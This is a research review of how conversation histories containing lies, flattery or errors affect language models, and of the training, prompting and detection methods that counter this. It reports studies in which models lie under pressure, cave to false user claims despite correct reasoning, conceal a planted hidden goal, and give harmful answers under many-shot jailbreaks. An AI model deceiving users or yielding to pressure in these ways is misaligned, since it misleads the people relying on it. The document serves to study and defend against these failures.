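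The training data contained none of those facts, so the model must already have known them. The measure reflects completeness as well as honesty, since a model can leave out a fact without lying. Training on ordinary chat data also increased truthful answers, though by less than honesty data did, and Casademunt and colleagues suggest that any further training may partly undo the censorship. Training on ordinary chat questions paired with another model's answers lowered the honesty scores. None of the methods the researchers tried eliminated false answers.

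Neither study tested whether a model stays honest after a dishonest conversation. Wang and colleagues, and Casademunt and colleagues, mostly asked their test questions in fresh conversations, so their results show that training can make a model more honest in general. That might also help after a dishonest history, because the model would start out more honest.

### How much harm a few bad samples do

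A mistake in loss masking could make a model less honest in unrelated situations, because even small amounts of bad training data can have that effect. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixed incorrect medical advice into an ordinary instruction dataset, then tested the trained models on MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure. With 1% bad samples, the honesty score of Qwen2.5-7B fell by 25% relative to the original model, while that of Llama-3.1-8B fell by only 8%.

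The effect was weaker than the headline implies on a second benchmark, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its written reasoning. For Llama, Hu and colleagues saw no clear rise in the deception rate with less than 30% bad samples, and at 50% the rate was back near that of a model trained on clean data. For Qwen, they say 2% was enough to raise the rate, from 18.9% to 22.8%. The steps between the reported figures suggest that the benchmark has about 180 items, so that rise is about seven answers, well within the noise. The steady climb to 26.3% at 20% bad samples is more persuasive.

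Bad data can also get into a training set without anyone adding it deliberately. Hu and colleagues simulated a therapy chatbot that learns from its users' ratings. One language model played the users, some of whom had "biased thoughts" (the study's term), and another played the assistant. The researchers then trained Llama on the highest-rated conversations. The rate of deception was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when a tenth were, and 36.5% when all were. The difference at a tenth is again small, but the overall increase is consistent with the model learning to please users who wanted something bad for them. A company that trains on its own long conversations would face the same problem if the assistant had flattered people in them and the model was trained to reproduce every assistant turn.

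These results are also relevant to self-report fine-tuning, in which half of the conversations teach the model a falsehood, far more than 1%. The comparison is loose, because each of those falsehoods comes with a confession and the two studies used different models. But Li and colleagues didn't run MASK on their model, so we don't know whether it lies more under pressure when nobody asks it to confess. Hu and colleagues trained their model to produce the bad samples, so their result supports masking the bad turns, not leaving them out of the training conversations.

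### No evidence yet on length

Li and colleagues, Chaurasia and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all trained on conversations with at most one dishonest assistant turn, so none of these experiments shows how honesty changes as a dishonest history grows.

The hidden-job tests come closest to a long dishonest history, since the assistant conceals its purpose for 20 to 150 turns before the interrogation begins. But Li and colleagues report only one score per task, and the longer tasks differ from the shorter ones in more than length. Their results hint that it matters which model wrote the history. When they interrogated the fine-tuned model about transcripts that the untrained GPT-4.1 had produced, its F1 score on the first question fell from 0.98 to 0.90. In the flights task, the share of details it disclosed fell from 55% to 15%. The model also could no longer resist a decoy, a harmless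 false purpose that the system prompt gave it to confess to instead.

There is a little evidence about how the length of an honest history affects a model. Casademunt and colleagues filled the prompt with the censored model's own truthful answers to other questions. This made it more truthful on censored topics, with the largest effect at 16 examples and a smaller one beyond that. Random chat exchanges also worked, so much of the effect may have come from having a long prior conversation rather than an honest one. Wang and colleagues found that 128 examples of honest confession were their best way of prompting for honesty without any fine-tuning. They report results only for 128 examples, so their study doesn't show how the effect changes with the number of examples.

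Repeating Anil and colleagues' NLL measurements on false answers instead of harmful ones, before and after honesty training, would give a slope. The training conversations would probably need to be longer too. GPT-4.1 already admits one planted lie almost every time, and the experience with masked lies suggests that a model learns little from a recovery turn unless the history is long enough, or the pressure strong enough, that it would otherwise fail.

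## Can training stop a model from building on earlier flattery and errors?

In ordinary use, most bad conversation histories come from the model's own replies. An assistant guesses a detail before the user supplies it, or abandons a correct answer because the user objects, and its later replies build on that turn. Training reduces both problems in small open models. Training against sycophancy mostly teaches a model to defend a good earlier answer, while training against accumulating errors teaches it to move on from a bad one. The studies measured task accuracy and whether models changed their answers, but none tested whether a model becomes honest again after flattering someone for many turns.

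### What happens when the earlier replies disappear

An experimenter can measure how much a model's own replies hurt its performance by deleting them and keeping the user's messages. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, did this with 48 school mathematics problems, each split into 4 to 9 pieces that the user reveals one per turn. Three models answered at every turn, with either the whole conversation or only the user's messages in context.

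In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four kinds of task. They replayed the last turn of each recorded conversation twice, once with the model's earlier replies and once without them.

| Model | Task | Correct with its own replies | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Mathematics | 69% | 90% |
| Llama-4 Scout | Mathematics | 85% | 96% |
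| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 6% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 60% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Calls to software tools | 17% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Database queries | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Python functions | 74% | 80% |

Every model did better without its own earlier replies in context, although the differences for Llama-4 Scout and for Python functions were not statistically significant. The harm from keeping the replies was especially visible in Mistral-7B, which tended to go on saying that it needed more information after the user had supplied everything.

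Deleting the model's replies also shortens the context and moves the user's messages within it, so Şenol does not attribute the whole effect to what the replies said. Zheng and colleagues are more confident and call their result direct evidence that a model's own history contributes to its failures. The size of the effect on tool calls supports their view, because these conversations are short and a wrong argument in an early call is easy to copy into a later one. Replacing each reply with neutral text of the same length would separate the two explanations.

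Şenol also ran 100-turn conversations in which the model had to track something, such as a budget or warehouse stock. With the full history in context, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions did not become harder. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy stayed 0.52 to 0.59 higher. This comparison tests a remedy but doesn't show why accuracy fell, because the summary removes the old replies, shortens the context and supplies the right figures all at once.

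The errors were also hard to notice from outside. As accuracy collapsed, the model's repeated answers to the same question still agreed fairly well, and its reasoning contradicted itself only a little more often. A model that has accepted a wrong stock figure can reason from it coherently. These errors are inaccuracies, not lies, but in both cases the user sees a fluent, consistent assistant.

### Learning from a copy that reads a cleaner conversation

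Zheng and colleagues built their training method, MAIGO, around the same contrast. The model in training, called the student, works through a task that the user reveals piece by piece, with all its earlier replies in context, including wrong guesses. A copy of the model reads only the user's messages. The copy's weights are a running average of the student's, so the method uses no stronger model or answer key.

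Let P be the student's probabilities for the next token and Q the copy's. For each token of a reply before the final one, the training loss is

d(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a user wants the cost of a school trip but has not yet said how many pupils are going, and the student's first reply assumes 30. In later turns, the student may give "30" a high probability because it has already written it. The copy's input does not include the number, so the copy gives it a low probability, and training lowers the student's probability. The student still learns from text it wrote itself, after the sort of history it will produce in use.

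For the final reply, the copy also receives a tidy restatement of the complete task, without the solution. About one training step in five uses the complete task in a single prompt, which keeps the student close to its original behaviour on ordinary questions.

Some replies also count less than others. If δ is the average gap between the student's and the copy's log-probabilities for a reply, and m is the median gap so far in the conversation, the reply gets the weight m / (m + δ). A reply with the median gap has a weight of ½, and one with three times that gap has a weight of ¼. Zheng and colleagues give less weight to replies with large gaps because they regard them as unreliable training material, even though these may be the replies that the history has distorted most. Average accuracy fell by about 3 points when they weighted all replies equally.

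The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over the four kinds of task.

| Training | Task revealed over several turns | Whole task in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 79.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.0% | 77.5% |
| RL that rewards correct answers | 55.2% | 79.0% |
| RL anchored to the one-prompt version | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| MAIGO | 66.1% | 78.6% |

The gain was largest for tool calls, where accuracy rose from 17.8% to 46.8%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by a similar amount on average, from 50.7% to 66.1%, so the method works on more than one family of models.

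When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen only on the final reply, it still reached 61.6%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from learning to answer well after a flawed history, and the remaining third came from also training on the earlier replies.

All the test problems were new to the model, but they belonged to the four kinds of task it had trained on, and the main experiment used a separate set of trained weights for each kind. A single set trained on all four kinds reached 68%, which shows that the skills can coexist but not that they extend to a fifth kind. The histories grew by at most one requirement per turn, and the researchers broke down the results by the share of requirements revealed instead of the number of turns. The results therefore don't show whether training reduced the effect of conversation length or only improved the starting point.

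A cleaned copy that reads a student's essay without the assistant's earlier praise can judge the essay afresh, and its probabilities could teach the model to do the same with the praise in view. But the copy cannot teach the model to take the praise back, because the praise is missing from its input. This is a serious gap for dishonest histories, and it is worse for the lawyer who asks whether the cited cases exist, since the copy would not know which cases the question refers to. The same problem affects harmless requests such as "shorten your second paragraph". These experiments could not reveal the problem, because in all four tasks the user's messages contain everything the model needs.

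### Learning to recover from one's own mistake

The problem is harder for an agent, a model that acts through commands or tools, because its mistakes change its surroundings as well as its context. He, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PIVOTOPD* using ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as heating an egg. A program with access to the full state of the simulated house can compute L, the smallest number of steps still needed to finish the task. The researchers call an action a pivotal mistake if it raises L or makes the task impossible.

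Across three Qwen3 models, 59% of the failed attempts contained a pivotal mistake. The first one typically came at turn 8 to 12 of 30, and the models then spent an average of 18 to 21 more turns without recovering. To see which turns mattered, He and colleagues replayed 72 failed attempts by Qwen3-8B and forced the correct action at chosen points:

| Replay | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No correction | 8% |
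| First pivotal mistake corrected | 59% |
| Mistake left in place, correct actions forced in the next two turns | 58% |

Prevention and recovery did equally well here, so a bad turn in the history doesn't necessarily ruin later ones. However, the program supplied the correct actions in these replays, so they show only that the situation was still recoverable, not that training a model to recover works as well as training it to avoid mistakes.

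Ordinary on-policy distillation, in which a better-informed copy of the model grades the model's own responses, barely taught the model to recover from its mistakes. It cut the share of failed tasks from 79% to 56%, but failures after a pivotal mistake only fell from 51% to 49%. The model learned to avoid its original mistake, whose median probability fell from 0.999 to less than 0.00001, but the probability of the correct action stayed below 1% at every pivotal turn the researchers checked.

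The reason is that this kind of training learns from actions the model actually tries. He and colleagues show that the expected update on the correct action a* is

g(a*) = p(a*) × (w(a*) − average w)

where p(a*) is the probability that the model tries the action and w is the training signal for each action. If p(a*) is below 1%, the update is tiny however good the action is. With eight attempts per task, the model would usually not try it even once. The same arithmetic could limit RL on dishonest histories. A model that almost never admits an earlier lie gives the reward almost nothing to reinforce.

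PivotOPD adds a teacher model that reads each finished attempt, picks out likely mistakes, and suggests a better action for each, along with good actions for the next few turns. Training has a preventive part and a recovery part, and both use a frozen copy of the student that receives the teacher's suggestion as a hint. In the preventive part, the hinted copy re-scores the response that the student gave at the mistake. In the recovery part, the hinted copy writes new responses from the situation after the mistake, and the student learns to produce them without the hint. This way, the student can learn the right action without first finding it by chance.

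The teacher does not need the program that computes L. In 78% of failed ALFWorld attempts, at least one of the mistakes the teacher picked was within one turn of a true pivotal mistake, at least twice the rate for randomly chosen turns.

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, training with both parts let Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of two student models, beat the best of 13 other methods by 5.5%. Qwen3-8B recovered from pivotal mistakes more than three times as often as after ordinary distillation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the method raised a Nemotron-3.5 model's fix rate by 3.2%, compared with 0.2% for ordinary distillation. This shows that the method also works on software, but not that recovery learned on household tasks carries over to it.

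The student produced all the bad turns, in ALFWorld attempts of up to 30 turns. None of these turns were lies, and recovery meant completing the task. By that definition, an agent that deletes the wrong file, restores it and tells the user that nothing went wrong would have recovered. A developer who also wanted honesty would have to include telling the user about the mistake in the recovery actions.

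### How soon do current models give way?

These errors come from the model's own guesses, whereas in a flattering history the pressure comes from the user. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long current models resist this pressure, but did not test any training method. One language model played a user with a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and wrote a new objection in each turn. The conversation ended when the tested model asserted the false belief as its own, or after 25 turns.

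The table shows the percentage of 100 false beliefs on which each model had given way. These figures include 2 to 8 cases per model in which it did not state the correct position even at the start.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 | Within 15 | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 92 |
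| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 |

Tang and colleagues are clearly right to conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy. But the rising numbers don't show that a longer history makes each further objection more effective, because a cumulative count can only go up. GPT-5.6 Terra gave way in 25 of 100 conversations in the first five turns and in 20 of the remaining 75 in the next five. Of the 47 in which it still held out after 15 turns, it gave way in only 5 by turn 20. The questions left by then were probably the ones on which it was least likely to give way, so these figures can't show whether a longer history makes objections more or less effective.

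Tang and colleagues analysed collapses in models with readable reasoning traces and found that the trace still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of them, depending on the model and scenario. In those cases the model seems to have told the user something it had just reasoned was false, which is closer to a lie than to a mistake.

### Training a model to hold its answer

*Sycophancy under Pressure* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes Pressure-Tune, which uses supervised fine-tuning on 11,190 short dialogues. In each dialogue, the user asks a multiple-choice science question, the assistant answers correctly, and the user insists on a wrong option. The model is trained to explain why that option is wrong and repeat the correct answer. A stronger model wrote these target replies with the answer key in its prompt. The only earlier assistant turn in each dialogue is the correct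 answer, which the experimenters supplied.

The researchers then tested the models on new questions from the same collection. After the model's first answer, the simulated user pushed a different option that was wrong. The table shows how often the model adopted the user's option before and after training.

| Model | After a correct first answer | After a wrong first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% → 12% | 100% → 34% |
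| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% → 42% | 100% → 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 19% | 97% → 45% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 93% → 62% | 98% → 80% |

Accuracy on the questions themselves barely changed, except in Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell from 80% to 77%. Zhang and colleagues also report clear gains on GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions that they did not train on. The training also helped somewhat against a different form of pressure, in which the user states the wrong answer in the opening question. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy under this pressure rose from 5% to 45%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose only from 53% to 59%.

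Writing such data requires an answer key. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, avoid this with a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from 2004 for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. The model responds 64 times to the same prompt. Each response contains an answer and a guess at how common each answer is. If a response gives answer k, its reward is

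log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) − KL(x̄ ‖ y)

Here x̄ is the actual distribution of answers in the group, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the group's predictions for answer k, and y is the response's own prediction. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted, and the second penalises bad predictions. Suppose a user claims a statement is true, every response predicts that 20% of the group will answer "false", and 30% do. In the first term, a "false" answer gets log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41, and a "true" answer gets log(0.7/0.8), or about −0.13. If all 64 responses answer "true" and predict that all the others will too, they all get zero.

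Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a very large group, a response that reports the model's own view earns a higher reward on average than one that repeats the user's. The proof covers only the reward, so it does not guarantee that training makes the model less sycophantic. If the predictions are poor, flattery can appear more common than predicted and earn a higher reward. In four of five runs, sycophancy rose early in training before it fell, but each setting was run only once, so this could be noise.

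The researchers trained on five-turn dialogues adapted from SYCON-Bench, an existing sycophancy test. The dialogues cover debates, stereotypes and questions with a false premise, and the user pushes back for several turns. The researchers made five training examples from each dialogue, one ending at each user turn. They filled in the assistant's earlier turns with short synthetic replies, each with a neutral sentence and an answer that stays the same throughout the dialogue. They avoided histories in which the assistant gives in, because these would demonstrate the behaviour they wanted to remove.

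Two scores measure the result. Turn-of-flip counts how many turns the model holds its position before first abandoning it, and number-of-flips counts how often it changes position. If a model holds its position for two turns, gives way in the third and returns to it for the last two, both scores are 2.

Average turn-of-flip on held-out dialogues rose in all five small models, by between 0.18 and 1.04 turns out of five, and the increase was significant in three. Of 35 comparisons across the five models, 16 showed significant improvement and four showed slightly worse results. These comparisons covered turn-of-flip and number-of-flips in each setting and the overall average. Each configuration was trained once.

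The scores can also mislead, because a model that ignores the user completely would get full marks in both the debates and the stereotype dialogues. The debates only measure whether a model repeats its first answer, and the right answer in the stereotype dialogues is always "false". Phi-3, which improved most, reached the maximum in both. Only the false-premise questions can expose a model that ignores the user, since their correct option varies. Phi-3 scored 2.96 on them, compared with about 2.5 for a model that never changes its answer.

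On single true/false questions, training with the truth-serum reward reduced how often the main model, SmolLM3-3B, changed its answer because of the user's stated opinion from 23% to 4%. Fine-tuning on examples with known answers reduced the rate to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation. The truth-serum reward is therefore mainly useful where no answer key exists. It also fits the definition of honesty better, because it pushes a model towards saying what it believes. It would not correct a false belief.

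### A firm model can be firmly wrong

Pressure-Tune and the truth-serum training both use conversation histories in which the assistant has behaved well. The model can fit every example by learning to stick to its earlier answer. That works as long as the earlier answer was honest, but if the assistant has already told a car buyer a false mileage, the same habit would make it defend the lie.

The Pressure-Tune results contain a hint of this problem. After training, models also resisted the user's suggestion more often when their own first answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because the suggestion was wrong too, which is fair as a measure of sycophancy. But they also claim that the method preserves responsiveness to valid feedback, and their pressure measures don't test this because they all use false suggestions.

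*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) has separate scoring rules for pressure and evidence. Pressure alone should not change a model's position, but new evidence should. For example, if a manager wants to accuse a colleague of missing a deadline on purpose, the model should not agree merely because the manager insists, but it should change its view if the manager produces a message in which the colleague admits it.

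Models also need to be tested and trained on conversations in which they should change their answer because they were dishonest earlier. The conversations in Tang and colleagues' test stop when the assistant first gives in, so they don't measure recovery. An experimenter could continue them for ten more turns and then have the simulated user ask for a frank answer. The obvious training data would be dialogues in which the assistant gives in on the third turn and corrects itself on the fifth, mixed with others in which it was right all along and should hold firm. The model would then have to check whether its earlier answer was true instead of learning to always repeat it or always reverse it.

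### Less flattery can mean more coldness

A model that resists the user more can also become less kind, which the training studies did not measure. Pulipaka and colleagues scored eight widely used models on 500 scenarios, each with five messages from a simulated user and five from the model. A judge model scored sycophancy separately from whether the assistant acknowledged the user's feelings without exaggerating them. With a single score, a model that stopped flattering but became dismissive would appear to have simply improved.

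The eight models tended to yield over the course of the conversation. System prompts that told them to put accuracy first reduced flattery but tended to make the models cold. How often this happens in everyday use is less certain, because the researchers made two versions of each scenario and preferred one that had already caused another model to fail.

A system prompt affects only the conversations that include it, but a fine-tuned model would carry any coldness into every conversation, so the prompt's side effect is a warning for training. Pressure-Tune's target replies typically begin by saying the user's option is incorrect and then list reasons, which suits a science quiz but not a student who has just shared a difficult essay. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no training-stage fix for sycophancy was yet established. Pressure-Tune and the truth-serum reward do not refute this,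 since both showed their gains on questions with a fixed set of answers, which leave no room for warmth or excessive praise.

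## Can the input be checked or changed instead of the model?

A developer can also check or change the conversation instead of the model's weights. Software can classify the conversation so far and refuse or flag it, add text such as a warning, or delete or rewrite parts of the history. It can also check the model's internal activations for signs of lying. Added text has sharply reduced harmful answers, and rewriting the history has restored correct answers after a user pushed a false claim. Detectors catch many lies, but if dishonest histories are rare, most of their alarms will be false.

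### Adding a warning or refusals

Anil and colleagues tested two prompt defences on Claude 2.0 against many-shot attacks of 8 to 205 shots. In one, they put 20 harmful questions, each answered with a refusal, before the attack. In the other, they put a warning before the attack and a short reminder after the final question. They told the model that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse, but that the question might also be harmless.

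With 205 shots, the warning cut the rate of harmful answers from 61% to 2%, and the refusals cut it only to 54%. Results for shorter attacks were similar. The paper gives these figures for its "deception" category, which covers requests for help deceiving other people. But its appendix describes 256 test questions from all the harm categories, so the figures may cover more than deception. That would also explain why the 61% rate without a defense is below the 73% the paper reports elsewhere for deception.

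Anthropic said that classifying and modifying prompts had worked better than fine-tuning. But the team left it to later work to measure how much this reduced the model's usefulness, so it isn't clear how many harmless requests the warning added to prompts would have made Claude refuse.

### One refusal at the end

SafeEnd, a defence Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026, adds the same example to every conversation, after the user's final question. The example is a harmful request followed by a refusal. The table shows how often the many-shot attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HarmBench requests, in the setting the study labels 32 shots.

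| Defence | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Filter for improbable text | 56.5% |
| Ten safe examples in the prompt | 55.0% |
| Generating five replies and ranking them | 52.0% |
| Safety fine-tuning (MTSA) | 28.0% |
| Safety fine-tuning (MUSE) | 25.0% |
| SafeEnd's example at the start | 58.0% |
| SafeEnd's example in the middle of the attack | 42.5% |
| SafeEnd's example at the end | 4.2% |

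The position of the example matters a lot. Position may also explain the 2024 results, since the refusals came before the attack and part of the warning came after it. But Anil and colleagues tested the two parts of the warning only together, so they can't show which part was responsible for the effect.

SafeEnd had little effect on ordinary use. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals, Llama refused 9.0% without a defence, 9.2% with SafeEnd and 28.0% after fine-tuning with MUSE. On a similar test, SafeEnd raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 1.6% to 3.2%. Neither test measured how the model treats a harmless question that follows a long run of harmful answers.

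Chen and colleagues justify SafeEnd with their view that examples in a prompt act like a temporary round of fine-tuning. Let Z(x) be the model's activations for the final question x, and Lᵢ its loss on harmful example i, which is low when the model would have given that harmful answer. With a step size η and N examples, they approximate the change in the activations as

change in Z(x) ≈ −(η / N) × the sum over i of ∇Z(x) · ∇Lᵢ

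Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The formula describes how one small training step on the N harmful examples would change Z(x). A refusal should then act as a training step in the opposite direction. They argue that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has taught the model to refuse all sorts of harmful requests in much the same way, which makes the refusal's gradient unusually large and focused.

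The formula doesn't explain the results well. It divides by N, so sixteen similar examples should move the activations about as far as one, but Chen and colleagues found that the shift grew with each added example. The sum is also the same in any order, which conflicts with the large effect of position. These models read from left to right, so text placed after a question cannot change the activations at the question itself, only what comes later, including the reply. A simpler explanation is that models are strongly influenced by the last example they read.

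### Do these defences hold at any length?

With SafeEnd, the attack success rate stayed at or below about 4% from 32 to 256 shots on all four models that Chen and colleagues tested at different lengths, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The 2024 warning also remained effective across the full range of lengths tested. These results look better than those from fine-tuning in 2024, where each added shot still made a harmful answer more likely.

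But these are success rates, which can stay near zero while the NLL of the bad answer falls steadily as the conversation gets longer. Neither study published NLL curves for its defence, so it is unclear whether the defences flattened the slope or only raised the intercept enough to keep success rates low at the lengths tested.

Both studies measured harmful answers, and refusing is a good alternative to those. But a refusal wouldn't help a car buyer who needs the true mileage. An honesty version of SafeEnd might be an example in which an assistant corrects a false figure it gave earlier, but Chen and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

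### Asking the model to start afresh

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether instructions can undo the effect of a false conversation on a model's factual answers. In each conversation, a simulated user argues for one wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, gently at first, then insistently. For example, the user might insist that toads and frogs are different species, although toads are technically frogs. The user then withdraws the claim, or the experimenter changes the conversation in some other way, and the model answers again.

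The experiment covered seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of 500 questions, which makes 14 combinations of model and question set. The main measure is

gap = P(wrong answer after the attempted repair) − P(wrong answer in a fresh conversation)

A combination counted as restored if the average gap was at most 0.025 in either direction and four other measures, including accuracy, were close to their values in a fresh conversation.

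| Repair | What remains of the false conversation | Combinations restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the claim | All of it | 2 |
| User admits to having been wrong | All of it | 2 |
| System message warns of incorrect pressure | All of it | 2 |
| Model is told to verify its answer | All of it | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | A summary without the user's advocacy | 11 |
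| Factual state of the task is rebuilt | The rebuilt state | 12 |
| Turns with pressure are cut | None of the pressure | 14 |
| Whole conversation is deleted | Nothing | 14 |

The two perfect scores are mostly a check on the method, because deleting the false conversation leaves something close to a fresh one. The results for the summary and the rebuilt state are more informative because both keep some context.

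The strict criterion slightly understates how well the instructions worked. After pressure, Qwen2.5-14B gave the wrong answer an average probability of 93% on TruthfulQA. This fell to 11% when the user asked it to ignore the claim, close to the 8% in a fresh conversation, but this combination of model and dataset still failed the criterion. In other cases the request helped much less. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder questions, Mistral-7B still gave the wrong answer a probability of 75% after the request, compared with 9% in a fresh conversation.

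The weak result for the system message is a reason not to assume that the 2024 defence would also work for false statements. The studies used very different models, but the difference in tasks may matter as much. A model can refuse a harmful request without deciding which parts of the history are true, but to answer a factual question it must set aside a specific claim that is still in its context.

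### How much of the history has to go?

Shnaidman took five combinations with large gaps and removed the user's pressure in stages, always keeping the final request to ignore that pressure. The average gap was 0.46 with the full conversation, 0.41 without the most insistent turn, and 0.28 without the medium and strong turns. It fell to zero only when all the pressure was gone, including the mild suggestion at the start.

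A filter that deletes only the most blatant lies or flattery might therefore leave much of their influence in place. For example, if an assistant first called a student's essay "promising" and later "ready for publication", removing only the second remark might not be enough. Conversation length doesn't seem to be the cause in these tests, because neutral dialogue left almost no gap.

Deleting a lie from the history can also keep the model from retracting it. If a dealer's chatbot has told a buyer a false mileage, deleting that turn may lead the model to give the true figure next time, but the model will have no record of the false one. The buyer would see two figures and no explanation. A summary could record that the assistant gave a false figure, but a person or a model would have to find the lie first. A model that writes the summary after reading the whole history might also repeat the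 lie.

Supplying evidence avoids some of these problems. Shnaidman kept the full conversation and added a block of trusted information about the question. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 37% after an ordinary request to ignore the user's false claim, and the share of answers that followed the claim fell from 41% to 4%. This is a best case, because the evidence came from the benchmark's reference answers and the model often needed only to repeat it. But some applications have a trusted source. Software for the car dealer could reinsert the repair records just before each reply, and a legal assistant could look up every case it cites.

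These results measure accuracy, not honesty. Under pressure from the user, the models changed some correct answers to wrong ones, but Shnaidman didn't establish whether they still believed the correct answers. The histories also contain both the user's claims and the model's own replies, and the experiment didn't separate their effects, so it's unclear how much of the influence comes from the model's replies, which are what make a history dishonest.

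### Classifying the text of the conversation

Software can only delete a dishonest turn or refuse a dishonest prefix if it can recognise one. Chen and colleagues' comparison included a filter that scores how improbable the input is under a language model, and it barely reduced the attack's success. This is to be expected, because such filters are suited to gibberish like adversarial suffixes, and a many-shot history is made of ordinary sentences.

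A language model can instead read the transcript and judge whether the assistant lied. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) studied such detectors in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, using lies that open models told in 12 settings. As in the MASK benchmark, they compared a model's answers with and without pressure, and had GPT-5 judge whether a changed answer was a lie. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to say whether the assistant had lied, training on half of the kinds of lie and testing on the other half.

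Hopkins and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, as Wang and colleagues did. AUROC measures how reliably a detector ranks lies above truths, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the kinds of lie in the training data, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it reached only 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. For example, a detector trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. They conclude that the detectors had learned the surface features of each setting instead of a general idea of lying.

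Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 without fine-tuning when simply asked. Models also did better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character. Giving a suspicious history to a separate model as a document to examine would therefore probably work better than asking the assistant within the conversation.

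A classifier that sees only the text can't catch every lie. It can check the mileage the assistant gave against the repair records if those are in the prompt. But invented legal precedents look much like real ones, and praise for an essay looks the same whether or not it matches the model's own assessment. In these cases the classifier needs an outside source or evidence of what the model believes.

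### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which have such a falsehood in the final reply. In most transcripts, an assistant gives an honest or false answer, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies honestly or falsely.

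The data include all four combinations of honest and false turns. If the assistant lied earlier but now admits it, the transcript counts as honest, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting a lie in the history. The probes therefore check the latest reply, and software could use them to stop a lie before the user sees it.

One part of FIBS closely resembles the problem of a model picking up lying from its history. Hollinsworth and colleagues generated long transcripts in which the assistant behaves disreputably, then had a model write the final turn, and it frequently lied. Another part contains honest and false answers to users who had stated a harmful intent. The researchers deleted that statement from 5,022 of these conversations, so where a model had lied, the stored history shows the lie without its cause. Both parts went into the training data, but the main tests used other kinds of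 dishonesty. The test scores are therefore only indirect evidence of how well probes detect lies from a model continuing a dishonest history.

To test a probe, the experimenters often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In one test, they trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and deny having this goal. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. In another, Chinese open-weight models answered Casademunt and colleagues' questions on censored topics, and the probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model. These results are far better than those of Hopkins and colleagues on unfamiliar kinds of lie. The FIBS training set was much larger and more varied, and many of the models were larger too, but no experiment has compared the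 two methods on the same lies.

The probes can also miss false statements. The cloud-company model had been trained to behave normally when it believed it was talking to a free-plan customer, although its weights still contained the hidden goal. When asked about the goal in this role, it again denied having it. The probe flagged only 2% of these denials, the same as its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense believes its denial in this role. A long history of false statements might likewise change what a model believes. A probe for lies would then miss a false answer that a comparison with the repair records would catch.

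### How many alarms would be correct?

Even with a high AUROC, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong if dishonest histories are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 has a dishonest history, and a classifier flags 99% of these but also 1% of honest conversations. Out of a million conversations, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 with dishonest histories, but it would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 flags, or about 1%, would be correct.

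In general, if b is the share of conversations with a dishonest history, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The table gives this share for a detection rate of 99%.

| Conversations with a dishonest history | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
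| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

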